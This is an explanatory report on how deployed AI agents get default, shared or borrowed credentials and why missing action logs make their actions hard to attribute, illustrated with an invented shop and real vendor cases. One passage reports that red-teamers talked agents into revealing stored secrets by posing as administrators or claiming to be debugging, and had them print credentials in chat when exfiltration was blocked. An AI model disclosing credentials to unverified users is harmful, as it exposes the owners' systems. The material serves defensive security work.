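# Default credentials and missing action logs in deployed AI agents

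## How a deployed agent gets access and acts

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. Besides producing text as a plain chatbot does, an agent can look up an order, change a database entry, send a message or run a program, and it continues until it finishes the task or reaches a limit. Businesses use agents for customer service, programming and office paperwork. These tasks require access to other systems, and the people who install an agent often give it whatever access is readily available, such as a key the company already owns or their own login. Some organisations also keep no list of their agents or record of what each one does, so when something goes wrong, they may be unable to find out which agent acted, who asked it to, or what else it accessed or changed.

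### The parts and the people

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes an agentic system as a language model plus external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. The harness is the most important part for questions of access. It is the program around the model that passes it instructions, runs its tool calls (the agent's requests to act or fetch data outside the model) and returns the results. Microsoft's *What are agent identities* calls roughly the same thing the "orchestration layer".

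Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in late 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as one open standard that replaces a separate connector for every data source. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server.

Usually one organisation, the developer, builds the agent product, and another, the deployer, uses it on its own systems and data. A firm that writes an agent for its own use is both developer and deployer. The six agencies divide the work slightly differently, among developers, vendors and operators, and their "operator" roughly means the deployer.

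In this invented example, an online kitchen equipment shop has bought a support agent from a software company, so the software company is the developer and the shop is the deployer. Marta runs the support desk. She and three colleagues, including Owen, type requests into one shared chat window. The agent has one tool for reading customer records, one for issuing refunds and one for sending email.

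Marta connected all this in an afternoon. The customer-records server is on the office network and requires no password. The refund tool uses a key the shop already had with its payment company. The agent sends email from Marta's own mailbox because she was logged in when she set it up. Nobody chose this access specifically for the agent, so each arrangement is some kind of default credential.

### One tool call, step by step

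Owen types that the customer on order 4417 should get her money back for a broken kettle, and that somebody should let her know. What happens next goes roughly like this:

1. The instruction arrives at the harness. The harness sends it to the model, along with the earlier conversation and a list of the available tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, what it does and which arguments it takes.
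2. The model proposes a tool call. Its output is a short piece of structured text with the name of the refund tool and the arguments, here an order number and an amount. No money has moved yet. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model only emits the request, and other software has to execute it.
3. The harness runs the call. It matches the name to the right piece of code or the right server, and the request goes out to the payment company with the shop's key attached. The model has no need to see the key.
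4. The outside system accepts or refuses. The payment company checks that the key is valid and covers refunds, then either pays out or returns an error.
5. The result returns to the model. The harness adds it to the conversation and sends the whole thing back, and the model either proposes another call or writes a closing answer.

Owen's one request will probably take four calls: find the order, find the customer, pay the refund, and send the email. Anthropic describes the harness as a loop that keeps running as long as the model's replies contain tool requests. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tool-call section of the current specification, advises client programs to pass execution errors back to the model so it can adjust the arguments and try again. A refund that fails with one amount can therefore go through with another a few seconds later, without any new input from a person.

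A person can step in between the proposal and execution of a tool call. The same specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show confirmation prompts, but it requires neither. Marta switched the prompts off in the first week because they slowed everybody down.

Some tool calls never pass through the deployer's harness. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and one request can trigger several searches before the reply arrives. The reply shows what ran and what results came back, so the deployer can still keep a record.

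### What the outside system checks

A credential is whatever a system accepts as proof of identity or permission, such as a password, an API key, a token or a certificate. An API key is a long string that a service issues so that a customer's software can call it. A token does a similar job, though it often expires and may carry a list of permitted operations, called scopes. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines as tokens that any party in possession of them can use. *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that a fixed API key likewise does not prove who is calling. When the payment company receives a valid key, it can't tell from the key whether the sender was the support agent, a colleague of Marta's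 or a thief.

A service account is an account that belongs to software rather than a person. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* explains that a program that authenticates as a service account can access everything the account can. If three programs share one service account, each has all of that access, and a log that records only the account name doesn't show which program acted.

An agent may use its own rights or rights that a user has delegated to it. Microsoft treats these as separate modes, and in the delegated mode the user controls which rights the agent receives. The shop's email tool works through Marta's mailbox, where she left the agent logged in as herself, so the mail server can't distinguish the agent from her. This isn't delegation, because she never gave the agent a limited part of her authority.

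The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has rules for authorization, but its *Authorization* specification (2026) makes them optional. A remote server that follows them requires a token with every request, returns error 401 if the token is missing or invalid, and should return 403 if the token is valid but lacks the necessary scope. A local server, which runs on the same machine as the harness, takes its credentials from that machine's settings instead.

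In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a customer-records server that a company had meant for internal use. It had no authentication, so anyone who could connect to it could query more than 5,000 records, with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The shop's records server also has no authentication, and only the office network limits who can reach it.

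The timing of the access check also matters. One scenario in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a support agent much like the shop's. The deployer grants a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up, and the agent keeps relying on those stored permissions. An attacker who takes over the component can then reach sensitive account functions that should have needed a fresh check each time, and from there move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

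### A wrong refund and a leaked email

On Tuesday morning, a customer rings the shop to ask why she received £640 for a £64 kettle. An hour later, another customer forwards an email from the shop containing a stranger's address and order history.

Marta opens the payment company's dashboard, which shows the refund, the time (18:52 on Monday) and the key used. A nightly script that processes returns uses the same key, and so does a second agent that the web team tried out in the spring and may not have switched off. The email is in Marta's sent folder, but she did not write it. The customer-records server kept no logs.

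Marta needs to know whether an agent did it and, if so, which one. She also needs to know whom it acted for. That could be Owen, one of the others, or perhaps nobody on the staff, if the model treated a line in a customer's message as an instruction. She needs to know whether the agent was allowed to refund more than the price of the order, and whether anyone approved the refund. She also needs to know what else it did on Monday evening, because until then she can't tell which other customers to warn.

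Attribution means establishing which agent performed an action, and for which person and organisation. It is hard, and not only for small shops. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked industry how to identify agents, how to handle authority that an agent exercises on someone else's behalf, how to tie an agent's action back to a human authorization, and how to make logs of actions and intent tamper-proof.

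Most of what Marta wants to know did exist on Monday evening, somewhere along the path of the tool call:

| Point in the tool call | What somebody could have written down | What it would tell Marta |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction arrives | The staff member's login and the text of the request | For whom the agent acted |
| The model proposes a call | The tool name, the arguments and the conversation so far | Whether the extra zero came from the request or from the model |
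| The harness runs the call | The agent's identity, the credential it used and any human approval | Which agent acted, and with what permission |
| The outside system decides | The credential it received, its decision and the time | What actually took effect |
| The result returns | The data or error that went back to the model | Which customer records the agent had read before it wrote the email |

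The table has no row for what else the agent did, because answering that question requires the log entries for every call, in order, and something that links them.

The harness is the best place to collect all this. In the architecture described by the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the harness's side keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only the context it needs. The refund server would receive an order number and an amount, but not Owen's request. A server also can't easily connect the calls afterwards, because the protocol has no session linking them. Every request carries a field that describes the client software, which could help identify which program made the call but would not name Owen.

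The outside system's own log may also fail to show which requests came from agents. The activity logs for Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft's office services, currently list requests from an agent's identity as an application's and requests from an agent's user account as a user's. An administrator has to match them against the sign-in logs to find out which came from agents.

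The MCP specification recommends, in one line of its security advice, that client programs log tool usage for audit. It leaves open the harder question of what each entry should contain. Even complete logs from the harness would not have given Marta Owen's name, because all four staff members use one chat window without separate logins and his name never entered the system.

### Why a script or an employee would be easier

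If the nightly returns script had paid out the £640, somebody at the shop could open the code, find the rule that sets the amount, run it on a copy of Monday's data and very likely reproduce the mistake. Scripts often run on shared keys and keep poor logs too, but being able to read and rerun the code makes up for some of that.

The model chooses an agent's next action based on the conversation, rather than following steps fixed in code. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that identical-looking prompts can lead to different actions because of randomness in the model, differences in the context it receives or changes in the data around it. If Marta repeats Owen's request on Wednesday and gets a correct refund of £64, she learns very little about what the agent did on Monday. This unpredictability also makes it harder to set permissions in advance. Booth and colleagues ask how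 a deployer can limit an agent to the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

Employees are also unpredictable, and they have no source code to inspect, but Owen has an account in his own name, probably with a second login factor, and Marta can ask him what he did. The agent may have no account of its own, partly because account systems were developed for staff and long-lived applications. By contrast, Microsoft points out that an agent might exist for a few minutes, or an automated workflow might create and destroy agents thousands of times a day.

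People often let agents use their personal accounts. NIST says this is already a common pattern and warns that an agent running under a user's local account can impersonate that user with broad access. It can also let other people act through the account, even if its owner didn't intend that. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that security testers found multiple agents that held individual users' credentials and were open to any authorized user on the internal network. Similarly, any of Marta's three colleagues can have the agent send an email from her mailbox, and the mail server will record Marta as the sender.

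## What counts as a default credential

A default credential is access that an agent has, or gives to others, because nobody chose otherwise at installation. The support agent has such access to Marta's mailbox. If its chat window were open to the internet with no login, it would also be giving access to others, since any visitor could order refunds. Access is a default if no one at the deployer decided that this agent should have it, even if someone obtained it earlier for another purpose, as the shop did with its payment key. The definition doesn't depend on how much the access allows, so a default credential can be narrow and fairly harmless.

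The usual definition in computer security is narrower. MITRE's *CWE-1391*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, reserves the term for a fixed value that is the same in different installations but can be changed by an administrator. MITRE calls a value hard-coded if the administrator can't change it, and predictable if each installation gets its own value but an attacker can guess it with reasonable effort. The narrower definition covers a factory password, but not a server with no password or an agent that runs on its installer's login. The wider definition includes all three because in each case the deployer gets a working agent without having to think about access.

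Default access comes about in four main ways. The vendor may ship the same secret to every customer, or the software may start with no authentication. The agent may pick up a login already on the machine, or it may run under a broad account that several programs share or that the vendor created.

### The same secret for every customer

Vendors ship preset passwords and keys to simplify manufacturing or installation, according to MITRE's *CWE-1392*. But an attacker who learns one can try it on every organisation that never changed it.

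ServiceNow, whose platform employees of large organisations use to order hardware and file support tickets, had a clear case of a default credential in 2025. Its chatbot, Virtual Agent, can take messages from outside programs such as Slack. Each connection has a "provider" record, which uses a fixed secret to verify that a message comes from an approved program and can then match the sender to a ServiceNow account. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that the providers ServiceNow had added for AI agents used the same secret in every customer's installation and matched senders to accounts by email address alone. Anyone with the secret could therefore message the chatbot as any employee whose email address they knew, at any customer where these providers were active. The customer's single sign-on and second login factor did not prevent this.

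AppOmni judged that these two flaws would have done little harm without the agents. An attacker could have sent the support desk a message in an administrator's name, but could not have read the reply. However, ServiceNow shipped an example agent that could create records in any table of the customer's database. In Costello's test, an outsider with no account used that agent to create a user and make it an administrator. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but the outsider was posing as the person entitled to confirm and could approve without seeing the question.

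ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the example agent within a week of the report. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and lists no exploitation.

This kind of default lets an outsider into many organisations at once and makes the outsider hard to detect. ServiceNow handled the conversation under the impersonated account, so an owner who checked afterwards would probably have seen what looked like an administrator adding a colleague. The owner might not have known there was a secret to change.

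The Paradox.ai case got more publicity but fits the definition less well. Paradox.ai makes Olivia, a chatbot that screens job applicants for most McDonald's franchisees. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tried "123456" as both username and password on a login page meant for Paradox.ai staff, and it worked. According to their write-up on ian.sh, *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, this made them administrators of a test restaurant whose only employees worked for Paradox.ai. At that point they had not seen any real applicant's data.

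A separate flaw gave Carroll and Curry access to applicants' records. The site fetched each application by its number, and the server didn't check whether the requester was allowed to see it. By lowering the number, they got other people's names, addresses and phone numbers. They estimated that they could access the records of more than 64 million applicants this way. In its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox.ai replied that most of the records were chats with no personal information, and that the researchers had downloaded seven, five of which contained candidates' details.

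Carroll and Curry call the login a default credential. Paradox.ai calls it a "legacy password" on a test account that nobody had used since 2019 and that the company should have closed. Neither description shows that other installations had the same login, so under MITRE's definition it was probably just a very weak password. It is a default credential only in the looser sense that somebody seems to have set a placeholder and nobody changed it. Despite the weak password, Paradox.ai did have login records, which it used to conclude that only the researchers had got into the account.

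### No authentication until somebody turns it on

Some software requires no credential unless the deployer changes a setting. Mage AI, an open-source platform for building data and AI pipelines, worked this way when deployers installed it from its official package for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster of machines. The installation put Mage AI's web interface on the public internet without a login. Visitors could use it to run commands under a service account that in effect controlled the whole cluster. Microsoft's security researchers reported in May 2026 that attackers were exploiting this setup.

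kagent, a framework for running AI agents on Kubernetes, also starts without a login, but it doesn't put itself on the internet. If a deployer later makes it public, any visitor can ask its agents in plain language to start a highly privileged program on the cluster. Visitors can also get it to reveal the API keys it uses for AI services. AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's own tool for building teams of agents, has the same two defaults, and the researchers showed an exposed copy displaying such keys in plain text.

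Microsoft calls all three cases "exploitable misconfigurations", which it defines as public exposure combined with missing or weak authentication. It attributes them to users' configuration choices. That seems fair for kagent and AutoGen Studio, where somebody has to open the software to the internet. It doesn't fit Mage AI, because its developer had made the official installation publicly accessible without a login by default.

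Only the office network keeps strangers out of the shop's customer-records server, which puts it in the same position as kagent. That protection ends as soon as someone connects the server to the internet, even for an unrelated reason such as letting a colleague work from home.

An outsider who has the address of an open system can do whatever the agent or its tools can do. The owner's log can still record the time, the network address and the command, but not who called, because the software never requested an identity. Microsoft saw MCP servers that made this worse by running tool actions under the server's own identity instead of the caller's. A personnel system or code store behind such a server would record the server as the requester.

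### Whatever login is at hand

Agents also inherit access from the place where they run. This often happens by design, through the software kits that cloud companies provide for calling their services. Developers don't want to write a password into their code, so the kit looks for a credential itself, in a fixed order. Google Cloud calls its version Application Default Credentials, and it looks in three places:

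1. An environment variable, which is a named setting that the operating system passes to a program. This one holds the location of a credential file.
2. A file that Google's command-line tool saves when a developer logs in for this purpose.
3. The service account attached to the cloud machine where the program is running. The kit gets it from the metadata server, an internal address that programs can ask about the machine they are on.

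Google points out that the order doesn't reflect how good each option is. It prefers the third option for software in production, provided the deployer has created the service account and given it as few rights as possible.

Suppose someone on the shop's web team writes an agent that summarises sales data stored with Google. It works immediately on her laptop because the kit finds the login file saved when she logged in last month. The agent acts as her, with a token whose default scope covers Google's cloud services in general. When she moves the same code to a cloud server that has no login file, the kit uses the server's service account instead, which gives the agent a different identity and different rights.

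Microsoft's *Credential chains in the Azure Identity library for Python* sets out a longer search of ten steps, nine of them on by default. The first three look for credentials meant for deployed software, and most of the rest look for a developer's existing login in an editor or command-line tool. Microsoft describes this search as the easiest way to start, but advises developers to replace it with one specific credential once they deploy. One reason is that changing an environment variable for the whole machine could alter the behaviour of every program there that uses the search. Developers have to switch on logging to see which credentials the library tried and which one worked.

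The software development kits from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, look for credentials in an order that varies by programming language, but each kit stops at the first valid credential it finds. The kits also try to renew credentials when they expire, so an agent's inherited access may outlast the token it started with.

An agent can also inherit credentials through a setting in the agent product. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents with little programming, the person who builds an agent (the "maker") can let its tools run on the maker's own credentials. Everybody who uses the agent then acts with the maker's permissions. If the maker can read a salary table, a colleague without access may be able to see its contents by asking the agent.

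In February 2026, Microsoft listed running an agent's tools with its maker's credentials among ten common agent misconfigurations. According to Microsoft, makers sometimes allow this for convenience during testing and because certain tools default to it, and the agent keeps the maker's permissions after publication. Copilot Studio now sets tools to use the end user's credentials by default and warns makers who change this setting. The remaining cases should therefore be a mix of old settings that were never changed and deliberate choices. Microsoft offers administrators a search that finds published agents that use their maker's credentials.

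Over six months, NVIDIA's red team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, tested several agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that were always running. The most common failure was a lack of control over who could use the agent. When a widely accessible agent had inherited an employee's credentials, the testers could misuse them through the agent, and often could also collect them for use elsewhere.

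The credentials were in ordinary places, including environment variables, saved command histories and settings files. Putting a secret in an environment variable is conventional advice, and NVIDIA considers it reasonable when only the owner's code runs in that environment. But an agent that can run commands can also read the variables, and somebody can persuade it to. The testers often succeeded by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging a problem. When network restrictions stopped an agent from sending secrets out directly, they persuaded it to print them in the chat. Instructions to behave safely didn't reliably prevent this. Agents that refused to respond to unauthorized users were much harder to attack.

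The person who gains from inherited access may be a colleague rather than a stranger. Either way, they get the rights of the owner of the login the agent found. As with Marta's mailbox, the outside system's log will show that owner's name.

### Accounts that nobody made for the agent

An agent may instead run under a service account that the vendor created or that other programs also use. The shop's shared refund key is an example that the shop created itself.

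Unless the deployer supplies a service account, an agent on Vertex AI, Google's platform for AI applications, gets one that Google creates and manages. For *Double Agents*, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a malicious agent and deployed it in a test project. The agent's tool requested credentials from the metadata server, as Google's own kit does in the third step of its search for credentials, and received those of the Google-managed account. These credentials let the researchers read everything in the project's storage, regardless of what the agent needed.

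The same credentials gave access to some of Google's private software images, though Google confirmed that they could not be used to alter the production versions. The token's scopes included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and the deployer couldn't narrow them. By default, the agent still couldn't read anybody's mail, because that also required permissions that Google doesn't grant automatically. Unit 42 reasonably counts the scopes as a weakness, since the missing permissions were the only remaining barrier.

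The experiment showed how far a compromised agent could reach, but gave no evidence that anyone had attacked a customer this way. Google changed its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses these accounts and recommended that deployers use their own service account with only the rights the agent needs. When another security company, XM Cyber, reported ways for a user with minimal permissions to take over Google-managed accounts on Vertex AI, Google answered that the services were "working as intended".

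Amazon had a similar default. Its starter toolkit for AgentCore, a service for running agents, can automatically create the roles an agent requires. A role in AWS is an identity with a set of permissions that a program can assume. The AWS documentation advertises this feature as "Instant Setup". Unit 42 found that the resulting roles gave rights across the whole AWS account when they could have been limited to the agent's own resources. AppSec Labs, which disagrees with shipping starter kits like this, reports that AWS responded by stating in the documentation that the defaults are for development and testing only. That helps deployers who read the documentation, but one-command setup appeals to people because they can skip it.

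An outsider usually has to get into the agent before they can use such an account, for instance through a malicious software package or by manipulating the agent in chat. The damage they can do then depends on the account's permissions and has little to do with the agent's job. Even a small agent that answers questions about opening hours can give an attacker access to the company's entire storage.

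The owner may overlook the account because somebody else created it. XM Cyber calls Google's managed accounts "invisible" identities. Google creates the Vertex AI account per project and product, so two agents in one project may appear under the same name in the logs.

### Leaked, hard-coded, over-privileged and stolen credentials

These words describe different facts about a credential, and several can apply to the same credential, though people often use them interchangeably.

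| Term | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Default | How the agent came to have or give the access | The secret ServiceNow shipped to every customer |
| Hard-coded | Where the secret is and how hard it is to change | An API key pasted into a Copilot Studio agent's logic |
| Over-privileged | How much the credential allows | An AgentCore role with rights across a whole AWS account |
| Leaked | Whether people who shouldn't see it can read it | API keys on an exposed AutoGen Studio page |
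| Stolen | Whether somebody has taken it | Passwords that malware copied from a Paradox.ai developer |

"Hard-coded" has two slightly different meanings. MITRE uses it for a value that the administrator can't change. Microsoft uses it for secrets that makers paste into an agent's topics or actions and forget to remove. The maker can change these secrets, but they bypass the company's normal system for storing and replacing secrets. Anyone who can view the agent's definition may also be able to copy them.

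The stolen Paradox.ai passwords contrast with "123456". Krebs on Security (2025) reported that malware on a developer's device in Vietnam had taken hundreds of passwords, many of them small variations on one another. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox.ai accounts of several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. To an attacker, this works much like a factory password, because one password gives access to several accounts. But it was not a default, even though it was weak, reused and stolen, because a person had chosen it. Paradox.ai said that few of the stolen passwords were still valid.

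Mage AI's service account was a default credential because the standard installation created it and attached it to the program. It was also over-privileged, since it effectively controlled the cluster. The open web interface let a visitor copy the account's token, so it could easily become a stolen credential too. Several labels also apply to ServiceNow's secret. AppOmni calls it hard-coded, it was a default because all customers shared it, and the flaw appears in the public record under "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges".

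The labels matter because each problem needs a different fix. An owner can cancel a stolen key and issue a new one, or reduce an over-privileged account's rights. Neither step is enough for a default if the next installation arrives with the same setting. MITRE rates two remedies as highly effective: shipping products without values shared across customers, and requiring the administrator to set a new value during installation. It rates allowing administrators to change the value, without requiring them to, as moderately effective.

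### Where the definition gets difficult

Sometimes a deployer does turn authentication on, but something goes wrong and the system lets people in anyway without reporting an error. Engineers call this failing open. One of MITRE's examples is a data-sharing package that uses preset secret keys if the administrator hasn't supplied any through environment variables. A deployer who misspelt the variable's name could end up with a system that seems to work but uses a preset key, which is the same in every copy of the package. That key is still a default credential, because it came with the package.

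ServiceNow customers can require a second login factor when the chatbot matches a sender to an account, but AppOmni warns that changing the setting isn't enough. A script linked to the provider must also contain the code that carries out the check. If an administrator changes only the setting, the access stays open. This is more an authentication defect than a default, because the administrator chose to close the access. It is also harder to find than a system nobody locked, which a review of settings will reveal. Here the setting looks correct, so the owner has to try getting in without the second factor to discover the problem.

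A product that is now safe by default can also remain open in older installations. Mage AI turned authentication on by default after Microsoft reported the problem, but someone still has to update or reconfigure copies installed before the change. ServiceNow updated the installations it hosts in October 2025, while customers who run the software themselves had to apply the update. Paradox.ai similarly tightened its password standards without changing the password on the old test account. Whether a product has default credentials can therefore depend on its version, when it was installed and who is responsible for updates.

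Copilot Studio steers makers towards requiring a login and warns those who select "No authentication", both while they design the agent and when they publish it. A maker who goes ahead has made a choice, probably a bad one, so the open agent isn't a default credential. Microsoft describes a help desk agent whose maker turned authentication off because the agent was "only" for internal use. The maker's employer may still know no more about that agent than about one that came without a login, since security teams rarely get an alert when such an agent goes live.

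Coding agents are the hardest case because they run on a developer's own machine and often need to do what the developer does, so they are designed to use the developer's access rights. According to AWS, such an agent takes its AWS credentials from the developer's local environment, and developers often give it their administrator role or even a production role. Those roles are broad because a person was supposed to use judgment with them, but an agent can misread a request and make thousands of calls in seconds.

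A credential is a default if nobody chose the identity the agent uses. Serverless, which makes tools for building cloud applications, has an MCP server that can use either a chosen credential or a default. Its AWS tools use a specific profile (a named set of credentials) if the call names one. Otherwise they run the standard credential search and use what they find. A developer who names a profile has chosen the credential, whether the profile is a restricted one created for the agent or an administrator profile. Choosing the administrator profile gives the agent an over-privileged credential rather than a default one. If no one names a profile or sets one for the server, the agent's access is a default.

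A carefully chosen credential may cover only part of the agent's access. Many coding agents can run shell commands, and AWS notes that they can use these to call its services without going through an MCP server. The developer may have given the MCP server a read-only profile while an administrator login is still available to any command the agent runs. The agent's access through the shell is then still a default, even though the developer chose its access through the server.

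The route also affects whether the owner can tell the agent's calls from a person's. AWS-managed MCP servers automatically mark the calls they pass on. Servers that the deployer runs add this mark only if someone programs them to, and calls the agent makes through the shell don't have it. Without the mark, a deletion by the agent can look the same as one by the developer.

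## How common open and shared access is, and why agents ship with it

Software on the internet that requires no credential is the only kind of default access that outsiders can reliably count. Most of the counts cover MCP servers, which are easy to recognise because they respond in a standard format. Two studies that contacted live servers suggest that between a fifth and two fifths of the MCP servers strangers can find let them use their tools. Borrowed logins and shared accounts may well be more common, but scans don't detect them.

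### Counting open servers

Zhou and colleagues, who found the open customer-records server described earlier, made the largest of these live counts. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices and services, for text typical of MCP and found 28,715 candidate addresses. Their script sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection, and 7,973 gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one false positive.

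Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication. Another 2,312 (29.00%) relied on a fixed token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, in which a user logs in and approves access for a particular program. A scan can show that a server requires a fixed key, but not how many people and programs share it, so some of these servers probably have the same problem as the shop's refund tool.

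Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, and the customer-records server was the exception. They don't report how many they examined, so the rate of serious exposures can't be calculated from their sample. The 40.55% figure is a decent measure of how often people leave authentication off, but not of how much harm results. It may also count some deployments more than once, because the team treated every combination of network address and port as a separate server. When they later checked 1,118 of the OAuth servers by hand, they set aside 387 as duplicates.

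The team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth for authentication and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. On 114 of them, anyone could register a new client program and have login codes sent to any web address. An attacker could register their own address, send a user a link to the real login page, and receive the code once the user approved. The attacker could then exchange the code for a token and act as that user.

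These 119 servers aren't representative of all OAuth servers, though. The team started with the 1,118 that advertised automatic registration, which is where the most common flaw occurs. It then dropped 316, presumably among the better protected, because strict company access controls kept the testers out.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reported a seemingly much worse result, that 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth. Padilla sometimes describes these servers as unauthenticated, but a server that requires an API key also lacks OAuth. Padilla reported how many servers let anyone call their tools for only one of the four scans in July 2026, and the figure was 106 out of 464, or about 23%. The 91.8% is also inflated because Padilla didn't test servers that answered the first message with an authentication error, which is how a correctly configured OAuth server should answer.

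In the same scan, Padilla gave 41 of the 464 servers the highest severity rating, which the study associates with tools that run operating-system commands for anyone who asks. Anyone who finds a server with such tools can take control of at least the account it runs under, and possibly the whole machine.

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) searched source code for lines that leave a server open, instead of contacting servers. The public MCP registry had 21,643 entries in August 2026, and Kraishan obtained code for 14,353 of them. Such lines appeared in 9.57% of the servers with code. Kraishan checked 42 of these hits by hand and judged 30 of them real, which reduces the estimate to 6.83%.

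Intruder, a company that sells scanning for exposed systems, looked beyond MCP. It used public logs of website certificates to find about 2 million hosts, many with names beginning with "ai" or "llm". Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, reports the results for four products:

| Product | Use | Found online | Open to anyone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Runs language models on the owner's hardware | over 5,200 | 1,652 | 31% |
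| Langflow | Builds agents and workflows | over 300 | 25 | about 8% |
| Flowise | Builds agents and workflows | over 2,650 | 92 | about 3% |
| Open WebUI | Chat interface for models | over 12,000 | 24 | about 0.2% |

Intruder benefits from alarming figures. Marr calls AI infrastructure more exposed than any other software the company has investigated, but gives no figures for the comparison. The counts by product are more useful, and they show that exposure varies more than the headline suggests, since almost no one left Open WebUI open.

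Ollama runs models that agents can use, but it isn't an agent itself. An open copy gives strangers free use of the owner's hardware. Ollama can also forward requests to cloud models, as *OllamaDrama* (2026) explains, so a stranger may be able to use a paid service at the owner's expense. An open Flowise server is a more direct risk to the agent's owner. Intruder found a list of stored credentials on one such server. Flowise hid the values, but a visitor could probably still have used the tools connected to them.

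### What the scans miss

The three MCP figures, 41%, 23% and 7%, differ partly because the researchers counted different populations. Kraishan's registry includes many servers that people run only on their own computers, where a missing login matters much less. The code search looked for lines that open a server up, so it could also miss a server whose author never wrote a login check. Zhou and colleagues started from two search engines, while Padilla combined eleven sources, including package registries and MCP directories.

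The population also changes quickly. Of the 464 servers Padilla confirmed on one day, 193 had disappeared three days later. Some were probably closed laptops, or test copies that a hosting service had removed. Two careful scans a week apart could therefore give different results even if both were correct.

None of these scans would have found a problem at the kitchen equipment shop. Search engines can't reach its customer-records server, and its payment and mail services look properly protected from outside. Only someone inside the shop could discover that three programs share the key or that an agent is using Marta's mailbox. Padilla notes that local servers, which internet scans miss entirely, may make up most MCP deployments.

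Scans also reveal little about the data behind an open server. Researchers generally stop once they have shown that access is possible, because reading a stranger's records would be a breach. Some open servers have nothing to protect, such as one that searches public documentation, but others could contain medical records. Intruder sent the word "Hello" to Ollama servers and concluded from some replies that the owners used them for sensitive medical data, but it did not investigate further.

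### Built for one machine, then put online

MCP began largely as a way to connect an application to programs on the same computer. In the simplest setup, the application starts the server and exchanges messages with it through the operating system. Other machines can't reach the server, and it runs with the user's permissions, so a login would add little. A server that accepts connections over a network, however, has to verify who is sending requests.

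The first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), left authentication and authorization out of the core protocol and allowed clients and servers to agree on their own methods. This version already included network connections, although Padilla writes that they came later. Its rules for them recommended authentication on all connections and advised developers to make local servers reachable only from the same machine. The risk was therefore known from the start, but the protocol left it to developers to act on the advice.

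A March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol specification added detailed authorization rules based on OAuth 2.1 but made authorization optional. Zhou and colleagues describe OAuth as mandatory from this date, but it is mandatory only for developers who choose to support authorization. The revision also recommended automatic registration of client programs, partly because manual registration "would create friction for users". Zhou and colleagues later found that automatic registration was open to abuse.

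The June 2025 revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2025) gave clients a standard way to find the service that issues a server's tokens. It also required clients to name the server they want a token for, which makes it harder for a malicious server to obtain tokens it could use elsewhere. The November 2025 revision recommended a safer registration method, in which a client publishes its details at a fixed web address, but still left authorization optional.

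The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol deprecated the older automatic registration and required clients to check, where possible, which service had issued a login code before using it. In 20 months, the protocol's maintainers made authentication considerably better for developers who use it, but authorization remained optional.

Improvements to the specification also take time to reach running software. According to Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed authentication and authorization in Model Context Protocol* (2026), developers in January 2026 had implemented the June 2025 version more widely than the November one.

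Ollama has a similar history. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) describes it as a tool for local use that installs with one command and has no built-in authentication. AWS and DigitalOcean now offer one-click installation on rented cloud machines, and Google Cloud publishes instructions for installing it on its own service. If any of these setups exposes Ollama's port to the internet, a stranger can copy or delete the owner's models.

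This is the best-documented cause, because the specifications and installation guides are public. It explains why so many servers could run without a login, but not why their owners ignored the advice to add one.

### Copied examples and forgotten demonstrations

Agents ship with open access partly because the settings people copy often leave authentication out. Kraishan found that three kinds of setting accounted for most of the open servers in the registry: those that make a server listen on all of a machine's network connections, those that let any website call the server through a visitor's browser, and those that turn authentication off. Kraishan attributes these settings to templates and frameworks, where they are the easiest way to get a server working.

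The documentation for MCP Framework, a kit for building MCP servers, shows how a server can end up open to other machines without authentication. By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine, so a developer who moves it into a container or onto a cloud platform finds that nothing can connect. The documented fix is to change the host address to 0.0.0.0, which accepts connections from other machines. Authentication is a separate, optional block of settings in the MCP Framework examples. The one-line address change gets the server working again, so the developer has no immediate reason to read about authentication.

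The address change doesn't always expose a server, because a firewall or another program may still protect it. Marr found fixed passwords in setup examples and in the files that start several programs together, which is a more serious version of the problem. Everyone who copies such a file gets the same password. Neither Kraishan nor Marr traced copied lines from an example to a running server, so the evidence for this cause is good but indirect.

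Demonstrations can also stay online after people start to rely on them. Padilla points out that hosting platforms such as Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face Spaces give each project a public address without requiring authentication. A developer can show an agent to a colleague within minutes. If the colleague likes it, the team may connect real data and keep using the same address.

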